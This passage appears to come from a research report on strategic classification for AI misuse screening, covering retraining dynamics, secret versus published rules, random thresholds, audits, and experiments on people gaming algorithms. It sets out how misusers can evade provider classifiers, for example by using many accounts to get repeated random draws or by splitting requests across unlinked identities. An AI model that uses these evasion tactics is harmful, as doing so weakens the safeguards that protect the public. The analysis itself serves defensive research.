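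The main test of the original theory was a simulation by Perdomo and colleagues, in which 18,357 people from a credit-scoring dataset could change three of their ten features, such as the number of open credit lines. Retraining converged within a few rounds when the simulated people responded weakly, and failed to converge when they responded strongly. Updating the model in small steps also converged when people responded weakly, even though none of the settings met the theoretical condition for convergence, so the condition can be too cautious. But the researchers chose how strongly the simulated people responded, so the test doesn't show how strongly real borrowers respond, let alone people who misuse AI.

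### Does it help to update faster?

So far the provider has moved, waited for people to respond fully, and then moved again. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) argued in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* that the order of moves depends on who updates faster. They call a decision-maker proactive if it updates more slowly than the people it judges, and reactive if it updates faster.

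The paper's example is a spam filter. If the filter stays in place for months, spammers do best by writing emails that get past the current version. If the provider retrains it every couple of hours and spammers change their emails only once a week, beating the current version gains them very little, so they do better to write emails that will still get through after retraining. The slower side has to plan for the faster side's response, which makes the slower side the leader.

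Zrnic and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, a proactive decision-maker can bring the process to the equilibrium in which it leads, while a reactive one brings it to the equilibrium in which the other side leads. They then showed that both sides can be better off when the decision-maker follows. In their linear regression example, people can shift their features by up to a fixed budget. With a budget of 2, a true effect of size 1 and no noise, the results are:

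| Who leads | Decision-maker's loss | People's gain | Size of the manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-maker | 0.40 | 0.40 | 2 |
| The people it judges | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1 |

When people lead, they manipulate the feature less, because they know that heavy manipulation will make the decision-maker put less weight on it. The size of this benefit depends partly on the set-up, in which everyone shifts the feature by the same amount but the model has no constant term to subtract that shift.

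One general argument for retraining as fast as possible is that, in a zero-sum game, moving second is never worse than moving first. The misuse that AI providers face is closer to a zero-sum game than lending is, though it isn't exactly one.

But the conclusion doesn't follow, because the theorem requires one side to be much faster than the other. In the simulations, the faster side made 100 or 200 updates for each update by the slower side. Zrnic and colleagues assumed that online platforms have this advantage because of their computing power and data, but a screening team also needs to find out which cases were misuse. In online retail, notifications of fraud can take days or weeks to arrive, according to *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021). Anthropic needed weeks to retrain its biology classifier. Bad actors with AI agents may well adapt faster than that, which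 would make the provider the slower side.

Misusers can also choose when to adapt. Zrnic and colleagues acknowledged that this would create a "meta-game" over speed, which they did not analyse. Misusers can exploit a provider that reacts quickly and predictably. Zrnic and colleagues cite reports of ride-sharing drivers who went offline together, waited for the pricing algorithm to raise fares and then returned.

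A proactive provider moves slowly, so it may take too long to find its best rule as leader. It has to try slightly different models and wait for misusers to respond to each. Under the guarantee that Zrnic and colleagues proved for one such method, halving the average shortfall takes 16 times as many trials. If each trial lasted a month, the provider's classifier would be out of date long before the search finished.

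Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a compromise in which the provider keeps improving its model privately and deploys only some versions. Earlier research they review found that deploying every update works particularly well when people respond weakly, but that training converges faster with waits between deployments when they respond strongly. A provider therefore needs to know how strongly misusers respond before choosing a retraining schedule.

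### Misusers who respond with a delay

The basic theory does not specify how long people take to respond. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, note that drivers may settle into new routes within hours of a change in navigation advice, while loan applicants may take years to learn how a new credit model works. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, added this delay to the theory by making the next round's behaviour depend on both the model and current behaviour. They found conditions under which retraining still converges to a point near an optimal classifier.

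A delay in misusers' response can even help the provider. In the numerical case with *e* = −1.2, if misusers get only halfway to their full response before each retraining, the estimates are 10, 4, 4.6 and 4.54, the same as if the provider had taken half-steps. Faster retraining does help in this case, because the provider corrects its model before misusers have fully adapted.

A delay before misusers adapt also makes a new rule look better than it is. Brown and colleagues studied groups that acquire information and resources at different speeds. Among misusers, an organised group might adapt within a day while a casual user takes months. A team that measures misuse a week after a change may conclude that the new rule stopped people who just haven't adapted yet. The team needs to know how long each group takes to adapt, and measured recovery times in markets for fake accounts give some idea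 of how short that can be.

A provider also shouldn't necessarily switch immediately to the rule that will be best once everyone has adapted, because, as Kehrenberg and colleagues point out, that rule performs worse in the meantime. In the earlier worked example, the strict threshold would burden honest users from the first day, although the old one would work well until misusers learned the rule.

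### Did the classifier cause the change?

Misuse patterns also change for reasons unrelated to screening, such as a new model release or a new kind of fraud. Ordinary drift detectors, which raise an alarm when data change, don't show whether the provider's own classifier caused the change. Retraining will provoke another response if the classifier was the cause, but otherwise it may be all the provider needs to do.

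*Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) describes a test for whether a change in the data is caused by the classifier's predictions or by something else. The test groups cases by the value of one feature and assigns each group a prediction, regardless of what the cases are. After a set period, it swaps the predictions. If the number of similar cases keeps rising or falling with the assigned predictions, the predictions are probably causing the change.

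In simulations with 100,000 cases each, the test detected strong effects in nearly every run and raised false alarms in 0% to 20% of runs with no effect. A standard detector that monitors errors missed the effects entirely, because they did not increase the classifier's error rate. A screening team that watches only its error rate could also miss such effects.

The test would be hard to use on AI misuse. It failed on credit card data in which 0.172% of transactions were fraudulent, and misusers may be even rarer among AI accounts. It also works only before behaviour has settled, so a provider that has run the same classifier for a long time may find nothing. The most serious problem is that the provider has to misclassify some cases on purpose, which it might accept for spam but not for help with biological weapons.

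### What blocking hides

Retraining needs labelled examples, but blocking users prevents the provider from getting some of the most important ones. Once the provider bans an account, it never learns what the user would have done next. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces a closely related problem in medicine back to 1983, when researchers showed that a test's measured accuracy can be biased if only selected patients get the definitive follow-up test.

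Fraud teams often make the problem worse by treating their own flags as confirmed fraud when they train the next model, according to *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022). If the provider in the earlier million-account example treated every flagged account as confirmed misuse in training, about 92% of its misuse examples would come from honest people. The next classifier would then be more likely to flag security researchers or biologists who resemble those people, and banning them would produce no evidence that the flags were wrong.

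Fraud teams learn about much of the fraud they miss because the victims complain. AI providers often don't learn about the misuse they miss, but they can read flagged conversations, so human reviewers can label many blocked requests. The reviewers may still be unable to tell a researcher from someone posing as one.

Online retailers commonly deal with the missing labels by approving a random share of transactions regardless of the classifier's output, as *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* describes. This gives them unbiased examples but lets some fraud through. If an AI provider left a random 10% of the flagged accounts in the example active, it would observe about 109 accounts, including nine misusers. That is a small sample, and nine active misusers could be far too many in a dangerous category. A safer option might be to move flagged users to a less capable model and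 monitor them, though users who notice the switch may change their behaviour.

Without a check like this, the provider has to extrapolate from the users it allowed. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) warns that nobody can assess a model's accuracy on cases whose outcomes were never observed. This also undermines the simple check for stability, since a new model may appear no better than the old one only because the old one removed the cases on which they differ.

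### What a provider would have to measure

To apply the theory, a provider would need several quantities, some of which it can get from its own records.

| Quantity | Why it matters | How a provider could estimate it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity *ε* | Determines whether retraining settles | Compare misusers' behaviour after several different deployments |
| *γ*, *β* and *L* | Set the limit on *ε* and on the gap to the optimum | Calculate them from the loss function and the range of the data |
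| Adaptation time of each group | Shows when the results of a change are reliable | Follow activity after a change until it levels off |
| Time to label cases and retrain | Shows which side is faster | Use internal records |
| Share of blocked users who were honest | Corrects the training data | Review flagged cases or spare a random sample |

Sensitivity is the hardest to estimate. Kehrenberg and colleagues knew of no work recording how data change across different models in real deployments. They explain that such a record would cover only the models someone had deployed, would be tied to one model design, and could be expensive or unethical to collect. Gower-Winter and colleagues found no real dataset in which anyone had established that a model caused the drift. No AI provider appears to have published an estimate of sensitivity for misuse.

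The closest real measurement comes from a study of Wisconsin public schools that Farina and Perdomo cite. The schools give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff, and the study found a sudden jump in actual graduation rates at that cutoff. This is direct evidence that acting on a prediction can change the outcome abruptly, a kind of response the original convergence theorem rules out. But those students were receiving help and had no reason to evade the model.

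A provider could start by estimating *e* from its own past updates. In the numerical case, each change to the estimate is *e* times the previous one, so *e* is −0.5 if the changes are −5, 2.5 and −1.25, and −1.2 if they are −12, 14.4 and −17.3. Real updates are noisier and have other causes, so the ratio would be only a rough guide. Still, a team whose corrections keep getting larger has good reason to try smaller steps before faster ones.

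## Theory: secret rules, partial disclosure and random checks

Publishing a screening rule helps misusers evade it, but keeping it secret can also hurt the provider. Theorists have found that this can happen when people who don't know the rule act on bad guesses about it. Whether it happens in misuse screening depends mostly on whether honest people need to know the rule to pass.

### The price of opacity

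Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, compared a bank that publishes its lending rule *f* with a bank that uses the same rule and keeps it secret. Applicants to the secretive bank estimate the rule from other people's results and respond to their estimate, *f̂*. The price of opacity is the difference in errors:

price of opacity = err(*f*, *f̂*) − err(*f*, *f*).

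Here err(*f*, *f̂*) is the share of people the bank misjudges when they respond to their estimate of its rule, and err(*f*, *f*) is the share it misjudges when they respond to the real rule. If the first share is larger, the bank would make fewer mistakes by publishing the rule.

A small error in applicants' estimate of the bank's threshold can change the result for many of them, because people who change their features usually stop just past the threshold they believe the bank uses. Suppose applicants' scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, the bank approves scores of 70 or more, and people are willing to raise their score by up to 20 points. If the bank publishes the threshold, everyone who starts at 50 or above gets a loan. If applicants believe the threshold is 69, those who need to improve stop at 69 and the bank refuses them. The estimate is wrong about only 1% of scores, but 20% of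 applicants get a different result.

Ghalme and colleagues proved that secrecy increases the error rate whenever the share of people whose result it changes is more than twice the published rule's error rate. Secrecy can correct at most the mistakes that the published rule makes, so beyond that point the new mistakes outnumber the corrections. Secrecy can also reduce the error rate, if most of the changed results are corrections.

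In a simulation with normally distributed scores, the price was about 0.5 when each person had seen only a few other people's results. It levelled off at about 0.3 once they had seen around 100, although their estimates were already almost perfect after about 30.

The researchers also used 20,222 loan records from Prosper, a US lending platform, with six features that borrowers could change, such as available credit. A simple classifier was right 84% of the time when nobody gamed it. The gaming-resistant classifier of Hardt and colleagues nearly matched that when simulated borrowers knew the rule. When they had to guess the rule from a few examples, its accuracy was about 9 percentage points lower, and with 4,096 examples each it was still about 4 points lower. Qualified borrowers with few examples fared worst, and the secret rule wrongly refused about half of them. One borrower would have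 qualified without changing anything. After seeing mostly refusals among friends on the platform, the borrower changed some features and no longer qualified.

The experiment used real loan records, but the responses were simulated. Borrowers counted as "qualified" if Prosper's own risk score for them was good, whether or not they repaid. The experiment therefore shows how much damage guessing can do under the model, but gives little evidence of how well real borrowers guess.

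Secrecy can do more damage if the rule keeps changing. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) models people who arrive one at a time and respond to a weighted average of past rules. Each rule counts *γ* times as much as the one that replaced it, so a *γ* near 1 means a long memory. Hiding the current rule, rather than revealing it, can multiply the decision-maker's mistakes by about 1/(1 − *γ*), which is 2 if *γ* is 0.5 and 10 if it is 0.9. In the example behind this result, the decision-maker has already found the right rule, but qualified people keep aiming at the old one until they forget it.

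In other cases the number of mistakes grows with *k*, the largest number of different starting points that people can disguise as the same set of features. Someone who knows the rule and can't pass has no reason to change anything, so the decision-maker sees their true features, but someone who is guessing may change them anyway, and the decision-maker then can't tell which of the *k* starting points they came from. Shao and colleagues proved that no deterministic method can avoid these increases in the worst case. They assumed that a perfect rule exists for the decision-maker to find, which an AI provider can't count on.

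### Do honest people need to know the rule?

These results come from lending and admissions, where honest people prepare for the decision. Ghalme and colleagues proved that keeping the rule secret can make people fail who would have passed if it were published, but never the reverse. Someone who knows the rule will pass whenever passing is worth the effort, so someone who has to guess can never do better. This makes it easier to tell whether the lending and admissions results carry over to screening for AI misuse.

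Secrecy therefore only turns some passes into refusals, which hurts the bank if the people refused are creditworthy. But most honest AI users never prepare for screening, so publishing the rule doesn't change their results. If this is true of all honest users, every changed result belongs to a misuser, and the price of opacity can't be positive.

How much the provider gains from secrecy depends on whether misusers guess the threshold too high or too low. In the earlier worked example, where the provider blocks risk scores above 5.5, half of misusers pass if they know the threshold. If they think it is 5.7, they stop lowering their scores too early and 10% pass, the same share as if they had not lowered them at all. If they think it is 5.3, 46% pass. Misusers who leave a small margin for error therefore lose little by not knowing the exact threshold. The provider blocks 8% of honest users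 in all three cases.

The mistakes in Shao and colleagues' main example also disappear, because qualified people make them by aiming at an outdated rule. A misuser who does the same may get blocked.

Applications for verified access are more like lending. A provider might let biologists or security researchers apply for capabilities it withholds from others, and these applicants need to know what evidence to submit. If the provider hides its requirements, a qualified researcher may leave out the document that would have secured approval. Secrecy can then do serious harm, especially to applicants who have no colleagues who have already been through the process.

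### Telling people part of the rule

A provider can also reveal part of its rule. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024), by Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, describes applicants who share beliefs about which rule is in use. The decision-maker may rule out some possible rules but may not lie. For example, a technology company might tell candidates which topics an interview will cover without giving them the questions.

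In one of the paper's examples, scores are spread evenly from 0 to 2, and people with 1.9 or more are qualified. People will raise their scores by up to one point to pass. If the threshold is published, the best choice is 2, but everyone who starts above 1 will reach it. The rule therefore accepts many unqualified people, and only 55% of its decisions are correct.

Now suppose applicants know only that the threshold is either 1.8 or 2, and believe that 1.8 is nine times as likely. Unqualified applicants go no further than 1.8, because continuing to 2 would add only 10 percentage points to their chance of passing, which isn't worth the extra effort. Qualified applicants are at most 0.1 away from 2, so they make the effort to reach it. If the threshold is in fact 2, every decision is correct.

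This works because applicants' mistaken beliefs about the rule happen to suit the decision-maker. Once applicants compare results, they will notice that nobody passes with 1.8. The decision-maker also needs to know what they believe, and Cohen and colleagues proved that finding the best disclosure is NP-hard when those beliefs can take any form.

Another of their results depends less on luck. Nobody games the rule if people think the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in a range at least as wide as the largest change they would make to be sure of passing. Each step would then improve their chance of passing by no more than the effort is worth. For misusers who would move up to 2 points, a range of 2 points is enough.

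Cohen and colleagues also proved that revealing everything is best if the decision-maker only wants to avoid refusing qualified people. If the decision-maker only wants to avoid accepting unqualified people, revealing nothing is at least as good as revealing everything, though partial disclosure is sometimes better than both. In the example above, full disclosure lets through 47% of unqualified applicants, while revealing nothing lets through none. The proof covers a single score and a threshold at least as strict as the true standard.

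For misuse screening, this suggests that providers should disclose more about some checks than others. A classifier that blocks requests for dangerous biology exists to stop misusers, and honest people gain little from knowing its threshold, so the provider has good reason to keep the threshold secret. In verified access, a wrongful refusal can stop legitimate research, so the provider should publish what evidence it wants, especially evidence that is hard to fake. It can still keep its methods for detecting forgeries secret. A provider has less freedom to withhold its rules where the law requires an explanation.

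### How much a secret is worth

The value of secrecy also depends on how much it costs a misuser to try again. As an invented example, suppose a new identity costs $5 and passes a hidden check 5% of the time. A misuser then needs 20 identities on average, so one success costs $100. Once the rule leaks, a success costs $5 plus the manipulation cost *m*, the amount the misuser must spend to look acceptable.

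| | Identity costs $5 | Identity costs $200 |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost of a success while the rule is secret | $100 | $4,000 |
| Cost of a success after a leak | $5 + *m* | $200 + *m* |
| Cost that secrecy adds | $95 − *m* | $3,800 − *m* |

In general, if an identity costs *c* and passes with probability *p*, each success costs *c*/*p* on average while the rule is secret and *c* + *m* after it leaks, where *m* is the cost of manipulation. Secrecy deters only misusers whose gain lies between these two amounts. Someone who expects to make $500 from a fraud will keep buying $5 identities whether or not the rule is secret. At $200 per identity, secrecy deters that person, but after a leak only a manipulation cost above $300 would.

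Expensive identities also make the secret harder to discover. If it takes 50 blocked accounts to work out a rule, discovering it costs $250 with $5 identities and $10,000 with $200 ones. If 100 misusers split the cost and share the answer, each pays $2.50 or $100. A provider whose accounts are cheap should therefore expect its secrets to be less useful and shorter-lived.

The calculation treats each attempt as independent. If the provider can link a new account to earlier failed ones, later attempts are less likely to succeed and secrecy is worth more. Secrecy is worth less if misusers learn from each failure, because their chances then improve.

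### Thresholds drawn at random

A provider that decides partly at random can keep people uncertain even after it publishes its rules. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) gives a simple example. Half of a population is qualified, and the other half can imitate them at a cost of 0.5, when acceptance is worth 1. Any fixed rule is right only half the time, because it ends up accepting everyone or refusing everyone. Suppose the decision-maker instead accepts everyone who looks qualified and a random half of those who don't. Imitation then raises a person's chance of acceptance by 0.5 and costs 0.5, so nobody imitates, and 75% of decisions are correct.

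They proved that the same principle holds more widely when the goal is efficiency, defined as accuracy minus the effort that qualified people spend on passing. If looking worse takes no effort, and changing in stages never takes less effort than changing directly, then some rule with the highest possible efficiency gives nobody a reason to change. Under such a rule, the chance of acceptance has to rise so gradually that no improvement is worth the effort.

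In the worked example, the provider would draw each user's threshold from a range and publish the range. It would choose the range so that 10% of misusers pass, as with the other rules in the table.

| Rule | Honest users blocked if misusers can move 2 points | Honest users blocked if misusers can move 4 points |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold that misusers don't know | 8% | 8% |
| Fixed threshold that misusers know | 42% | 75% |
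| Random threshold from a range that misusers know | 10% | 19% |

The ranges are 4.4 to 6.4 for misusers who can move 2 points, and 3 to 7 for those who can move 4. With the random threshold, nobody gains by moving, so the scores stay as informative as they were before the rule leaked. In this example, a rule that everyone knows works almost as well as a secret one.

The result depends on the provider correctly judging how determined misusers are. If it sets the range for misusers who can move 2 points but they can move 4, 68% of them pass, compared with 50% under a known fixed threshold of 3.5. A provider that is unsure should therefore choose a wider range than it thinks it needs.

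Each person also has to be limited to one draw, so even with randomness the screener needs to link accounts held by the same person. A misuser with a score of 6 has about a 21% chance of passing under the range for 2 points. With ten accounts and a new draw for each, the chance that at least one passes is about 90%.

Braverman and Garg also pointed out that the provider will be tempted to abandon the random rule, because a fixed threshold would classify people more accurately if nobody has changed their features. They proved that whenever a random rule beats every fixed one, the decision-maker can improve its accuracy further by breaking its promise to use the random rule. But if people expect that, they start gaming again. Putting low weight on gameable signals, as in Frankel and Kartik, requires similar discipline. The law may also require identical applicants to get identical decisions.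 Braverman and Garg suggested adding noise to the signals instead, for example by restricting what the decision-maker sees, because this is easier to stick to than ignoring information it already has.

*Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (Geary and Gouk, 2025) extended the argument beyond one-dimensional scores. The best random mixture of rules is never worse than the best fixed rule, because the mixture can put all its weight on that rule. Geary and Gouk proved that the mixture is strictly better if even the best fixed rule makes mistakes and there are two equally good rules that people can't game with the same change. Two classifiers that rely on different hard-to-fake signals might meet the second condition, because a misuser would have to prepare for one and risk facing the other.

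Those results assume that the decision-maker already knows enough to choose the best mixture. Hutton, Melrod and Shao (2026) asked whether randomness also helps while the decision-maker is still learning, in *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification*. Let *d* measure how complex the possible rules are and Δ be the largest number of disguises available from one starting point. If a perfect rule exists, deterministic methods can make about *d*Δ mistakes in the worst case. A randomised method makes about √(*Td*) mistakes over *T* cases, ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor. With *d* = 5 and Δ = 20, the randomised method makes roughly 50 mistakes after 500 cases, compared with 100 for deterministic methods. The advantage is gone by about 2,000 cases, and Hutton and colleagues proved that no randomised method can do fundamentally better than the deterministic limit in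 the long run.

They also cite earlier work showing that a learner does better if it reveals each randomly drawn rule before people respond. That finding probably doesn't carry over to request blocking, because their measure counts an honest person who adapts and passes as a success. If only misusers adapt, showing them the drawn rule can only help them get past a given mixture of rules.

### What security patrols can assume

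Airports have faced the same problem with patrols, which attackers can watch. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) describes software that schedules checkpoints and dog patrols at Los Angeles International Airport, and a similar system that assigns US air marshals to flights. Both systems choose schedules at random, with probabilities that are optimal even if attackers know them.

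An attacker who watches for long enough can learn how often each target has a guard. But as *The Mysteries of Security Games* (2016) explains, the attacker has to plan before the defender draws the day's schedule, and so can't observe it. For a screening team, a leaked draw is therefore very different from a leaked policy, because it shows which cases will be checked and not just how likely each check is.

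Suppose a provider can fully review only one of two products each day. A misuser gains 3 from product A or 1 from product B if that product is not under review that day, and nothing if it is. If the provider always reviews A, the misuser switches to B and gains 1. If it reviews A on a random 75% of days and B on the rest, the misuser expects 0.75 from either product, even knowing the percentages. But a misuser who learns each day's schedule from an insider always picks the unreviewed product and gains 1.5 on average. The provider could safely publish the percentages but should restrict access to the schedule.

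Publishing a policy can even help. In a small example game from Korzhyk and colleagues, a player who publicly commits to choosing between two actions at random gets a payoff of 2.5, compared with 1 if both sides move simultaneously. They also proved that a defender often loses nothing by planning for a leak. If a guard who can cover a group of targets can also cover any part of that group, the defender's best strategy against an attacker who knows the policy is also an equilibrium strategy when the attacker doesn't know it.

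The equivalence may not hold if the attacker can strike several targets at once, which is easy for a misuser with several accounts. In the two-product example, someone who uses both products every day gains 1.5 on average under the random schedule, and the provider would do better to review A every day. The models also assume that the defender knows roughly what each target is worth to the attacker.

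### Random reviews

Some signals are useful but easy to fake, such as a stated research purpose. Instead of giving them little weight, a provider can accept them and check a random sample. Suppose a misuser gains *G* if nobody checks and loses *L* if caught, and the provider reviews a share *q* of accounts. Cheating doesn't pay if (1 − *q*)*G* is less than *qL*, which means

*q* > *G*/(*G* + *L*).

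If *G* is $100 and *L* is $20, the provider has to review more than 83% of accounts. If *L* is $900, just over 10% is enough. The formula assumes that a review always catches a misuser. If it catches only half of them, the provider needs to review twice as many accounts, which is impossible when the required rate is above 50%.

Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik (2020), in *Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification*, derived the same condition for social services that allocate a limited number of places. They also studied which reports to check when everyone above a threshold qualifies. The best policy an agency can announce is to audit at random, giving everyone who could have gained by lying the same chance of being checked. If the agency checked some claims less often, liars would make those claims. It should skip reports that must be true and always check reports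 that can't be true. This result assumes that all lies are equally easy to tell.

Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, added the manipulation cost. For a misuser with no honest way to pass, their condition becomes

*q* ≥ (*G* − *m*)/(*G* + *L*).

With *G* at $100, *L* at $20 and a manipulation cost of $40, the required rate drops from 83% to 50%. Random reviews and hard-to-fake signals therefore reinforce each other. An honest alternative reduces the required rate further. In one of the paper's examples, earning a credential lowers an applicant's payoff by 0.6, misreporting assets lowers it by 0.2, and being caught leaves the applicant 2 worse off than being accepted. With a 5% chance of detection, misreporting lowers the expected payoff by 0.3, so the applicant lies. With a 40% chance, it lowers the expected payoff by 1.0, so the applicant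 earns the credential.

The difficulty for an AI provider is that *L* may be very small, since a banned user may lose only the account. If *L* is just the price of a new identity and the gain is still $100, the provider has to review 95% of accounts when an identity costs $5 and 33% when it costs $200.

Reviewing an account's requests over time makes misusers easier to catch. Suppose a harmful project takes 20 requests, and reviewing any one of them would expose and end it. Reviewing 9% of requests then gives about an 85% chance of catching the misuser before the project is finished, which is enough even when *L* is only $20. This advantage depends on knowing that the requests belong together. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, found that reliable protection against misuse spread over unlinked accounts needs account linkage, costly identities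 or another independent signal.

More reviewing isn't always better, because reviewers make mistakes. If they wrongly ban 0.1% of the honest users they check, a provider with a million accounts bans about 100 honest people at a review rate of 10% and about 830 at 83%. In Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's model, overall welfare is highest at the lowest rate that deters gaming. If some misusers have more to lose than others, the best uniform rate deters only some of them, so remaining misuse doesn't prove that the reviews have failed.

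The model also predicts a conflict over penalties. A misuser cares only about the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty, so a provider can get the same deterrence from frequent checks with mild penalties or rare checks with severe ones. A firm that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations prefers rare checks and severe penalties, while a planner who counts that harm prefers frequent checks and mild penalties. An AI provider saves money by reviewing few accounts and banning people permanently, but a researcher it bans by mistake may lose months of work.

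Random reviews suit misuse that takes time or is repeated, such as fraud. They are much weaker against someone who needs only one dangerous answer, because a later review can't undo the disclosure, and a person willing to cause mass harm may not care about losing an account.

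## Controlled experiments on adaptation to a known rule

The theoretical results depend on how hard signals are to fake and how well people respond to a rule, and experiments can measure both. If researchers show a rule to randomly chosen participants and hide it from the rest, they can attribute the difference in behaviour to the disclosure. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment on people trying to misuse AI. The closest evidence comes from phone users in Kenya, simulated applicants who take advice from language models, and testers whom Anthropic paid to defeat its classifiers.

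### Paying phone users to game an algorithm

*Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) describes a field experiment with 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. Participants installed an app that recorded over 1,000 features of their phone use. The app imitated those of Kenya's digital lenders, which use such data to decide who gets a loan. Financial regulations kept the researchers from making loans, so they paid participants according to what an algorithm inferred about them, such as their income.

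The experiment ran for 27 weeks, according to an online appendix by Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026). For the first 19 weeks, the researchers recorded normal behaviour and offered payments for changing one behaviour at a time, such as a few cents for every call received. In the last eight weeks, they offered up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) for tasks such as using a phone the way a high earner does. They assigned participants at random to an ordinary rule or a manipulation-aware one, and either disclosed the rule or kept it hidden. Participants who saw the rule got a formula in plain language and a calculator that showed how much different behaviour would earn them.

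The payments for single behaviours revealed the manipulation costs. The researchers assumed that effort rises with the square of the change, in which case people change a behaviour by the payment per action divided by its cost. Their estimates imply these responses to a payment of one cent per action:

| Behaviour | Manipulation cost (cents per action squared) | Extra actions per week for one cent each |
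|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | 29 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 27 |
| Calls made | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Calls received | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Different people who text the user | 6.04 | 0.17 |

Participants could raise the number of texts they received almost as easily as the number they sent. Getting a text from one more person was about 160 times as costly by this measure, although that is a bigger change than one more text. For AI providers, signals that require many other people's cooperation might likewise be harder to fake than simple counts of activity.

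People also differed in how easily they could game the rule, with someone at the 90th percentile of ability finding it twice as easy as someone at the 10th. Self-described technical skill explained little of this difference, since people who reported advanced skills found it only 9% easier.

The manipulation-aware rule used these estimates to put less weight on behaviours that were easy to change. In predicting income, it cut the weight on texts sent by 73% and the weight on calls made by only 13%. It also replaced texts received with evening texts, which were somewhat harder to manipulate.

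### What disclosure did to accuracy

The researchers measured accuracy by the typical gap between what a rule paid and what it should have paid, given the person's actual income or other characteristic. These are the results across all eight characteristics they tested:

| Situation | Error of ordinary rule | Error of manipulation-aware rule |
|---|---|---|
| No reward for changing behaviour | $3.66 | $3.74 |
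| Reward, rule hidden | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Reward, rule disclosed | $4.64 | $4.13 |
| Researchers' forecast for disclosure | $7.78 | $4.02 |

Disclosing the ordinary rule raised its error by 23%. Switching to the manipulation-aware rule at the time of disclosure limited the increase to 9.3%. The manipulation-aware rule's advantage under disclosure was statistically significant across all the characteristics together, but not for income alone. When nobody had a reason to game the rules, its error was only about 2% higher than the ordinary rule's.

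However, the rules were already poor predictors. Their errors were about as large as the average payment, and the 23% is an increase on that. The researchers also chose characteristics partly because the two kinds of rule differed on them, and they acknowledge that this favours cases sensitive to manipulation. A provider that picked its signals for other reasons might gain less. Payments also rose gradually with the score, whereas with an AI provider's threshold, a small change in score can decide whether a user gets access or a ban.

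The researchers' best-response model predicted that disclosure would more than double the ordinary rule's error, but participants raised it by much less. The model's forecast for the manipulation-aware rule was close. The model may therefore be more useful for designing a new rule than for predicting how badly an existing one will fail after a leak.

Hiding the rule helped mainly because participants guessed badly. When they didn't know the rule, only 38.5% of the estimated changes in behaviour went in the direction it rewarded, compared with 75.4% when it was disclosed. For instance, high earners in the sample made more calls and sent fewer texts, but people trying to look like high earners without knowing the rule tended to do the opposite. That difference was not statistically significant.

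Participants who saw a rule had about six days to respond before the week's challenge ended, so adaptation to a disclosed rule can begin within a week. According to an earlier version of the study, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), the researchers also helped participants adapt. They ran focus groups on effective ways to change each behaviour and discussed such methods with participants at enrolment, aiming to imitate what people would eventually learn by themselves.

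### Estimating the damage before a leak

A provider can't safely test disclosure by showing its real rule to a few users, because they may pass it on. The Kenyan method could avoid this problem. The researchers measured how hard it was for people to change many behaviours, including ones that the final rules never used, and then calculated how people would respond to a rule that used any combination of them. They predicted that disclosing the manipulation-aware rules would raise the error by 9.8%, and they measured a rise of 9.3%.

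An AI provider could similarly pay testers to change individual signals without telling them which signals it uses or how it weights them. The accuracy of the estimates would depend on how closely the testers resemble misusers, who may have more skill and better tools.

Asking people to guess manipulation costs is cheaper than measuring them, but less reliable. Björkegren and colleagues asked 171 people, most of them online survey workers, how Kenyans would respond to payments. The costs implied by their answers had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured costs. For income, a rule built on these guesses still achieved about 80% of the accuracy gain that the researchers predicted from using measured costs, but for intelligence it achieved none. A screening team with no data on manipulation costs might do well to start with informed guesses, but it should check the most important ones.

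In simulations based on the measured costs, the manipulation-aware rule did better than removing every signal that is easy to fake. Removing them all discarded useful information, so the manipulation-aware rule gained by keeping some of them at a lower weight.

### Advice from a language model

Many Kenyan participants guessed a hidden rule wrongly, but bad actors can now ask a language model to guess for them. *How Strategic Agents Respond* (Xie, Rauch and Zhang, 2025) simulated 1,000 people in each of five settings and asked GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, without giving them the rule, how each person should divide their effort to get a better result. It compared the advice with a theoretical best response calculated from the rule. The table shows the average gain in score, on a scale from 0 to 1.

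| Setting | Theoretical response | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 0.273 | 0.212 | 0.160 | 0.312 |
| Personal income | 0.023 | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.014 |
| Law school | 0.081 | 0.072 | 0.078 | 0.083 |
| Loan approval | 0.095 | 0.010 | 0.007 | 0.002 |
| Public assistance | 0.215 | 0.219 | 0.220 | 0.179 |

In four of the settings, the advice achieved at least about 60% of the theoretical gain. It sometimes slightly exceeded the theoretical gain because the models recommended more effort than the extra score was worth.

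Loan approval was the exception. The theoretical response was mostly to increase the number of real estate loans, which this classifier happened to reward. GPT-5's more conventional advice, such as reducing debt and raising income, gained almost nothing.

If misusers take such advice, secrecy will probably protect a rule less when its signals are common sense. Even without a leak from the provider, a language model might be able to describe what an ordinary customer's account looks like. Less obvious signals should be harder to guess, but a provider would need to check that they distinguish misusers and don't just reflect a quirk in its data. It would also find them harder to explain to someone it blocked by mistake.

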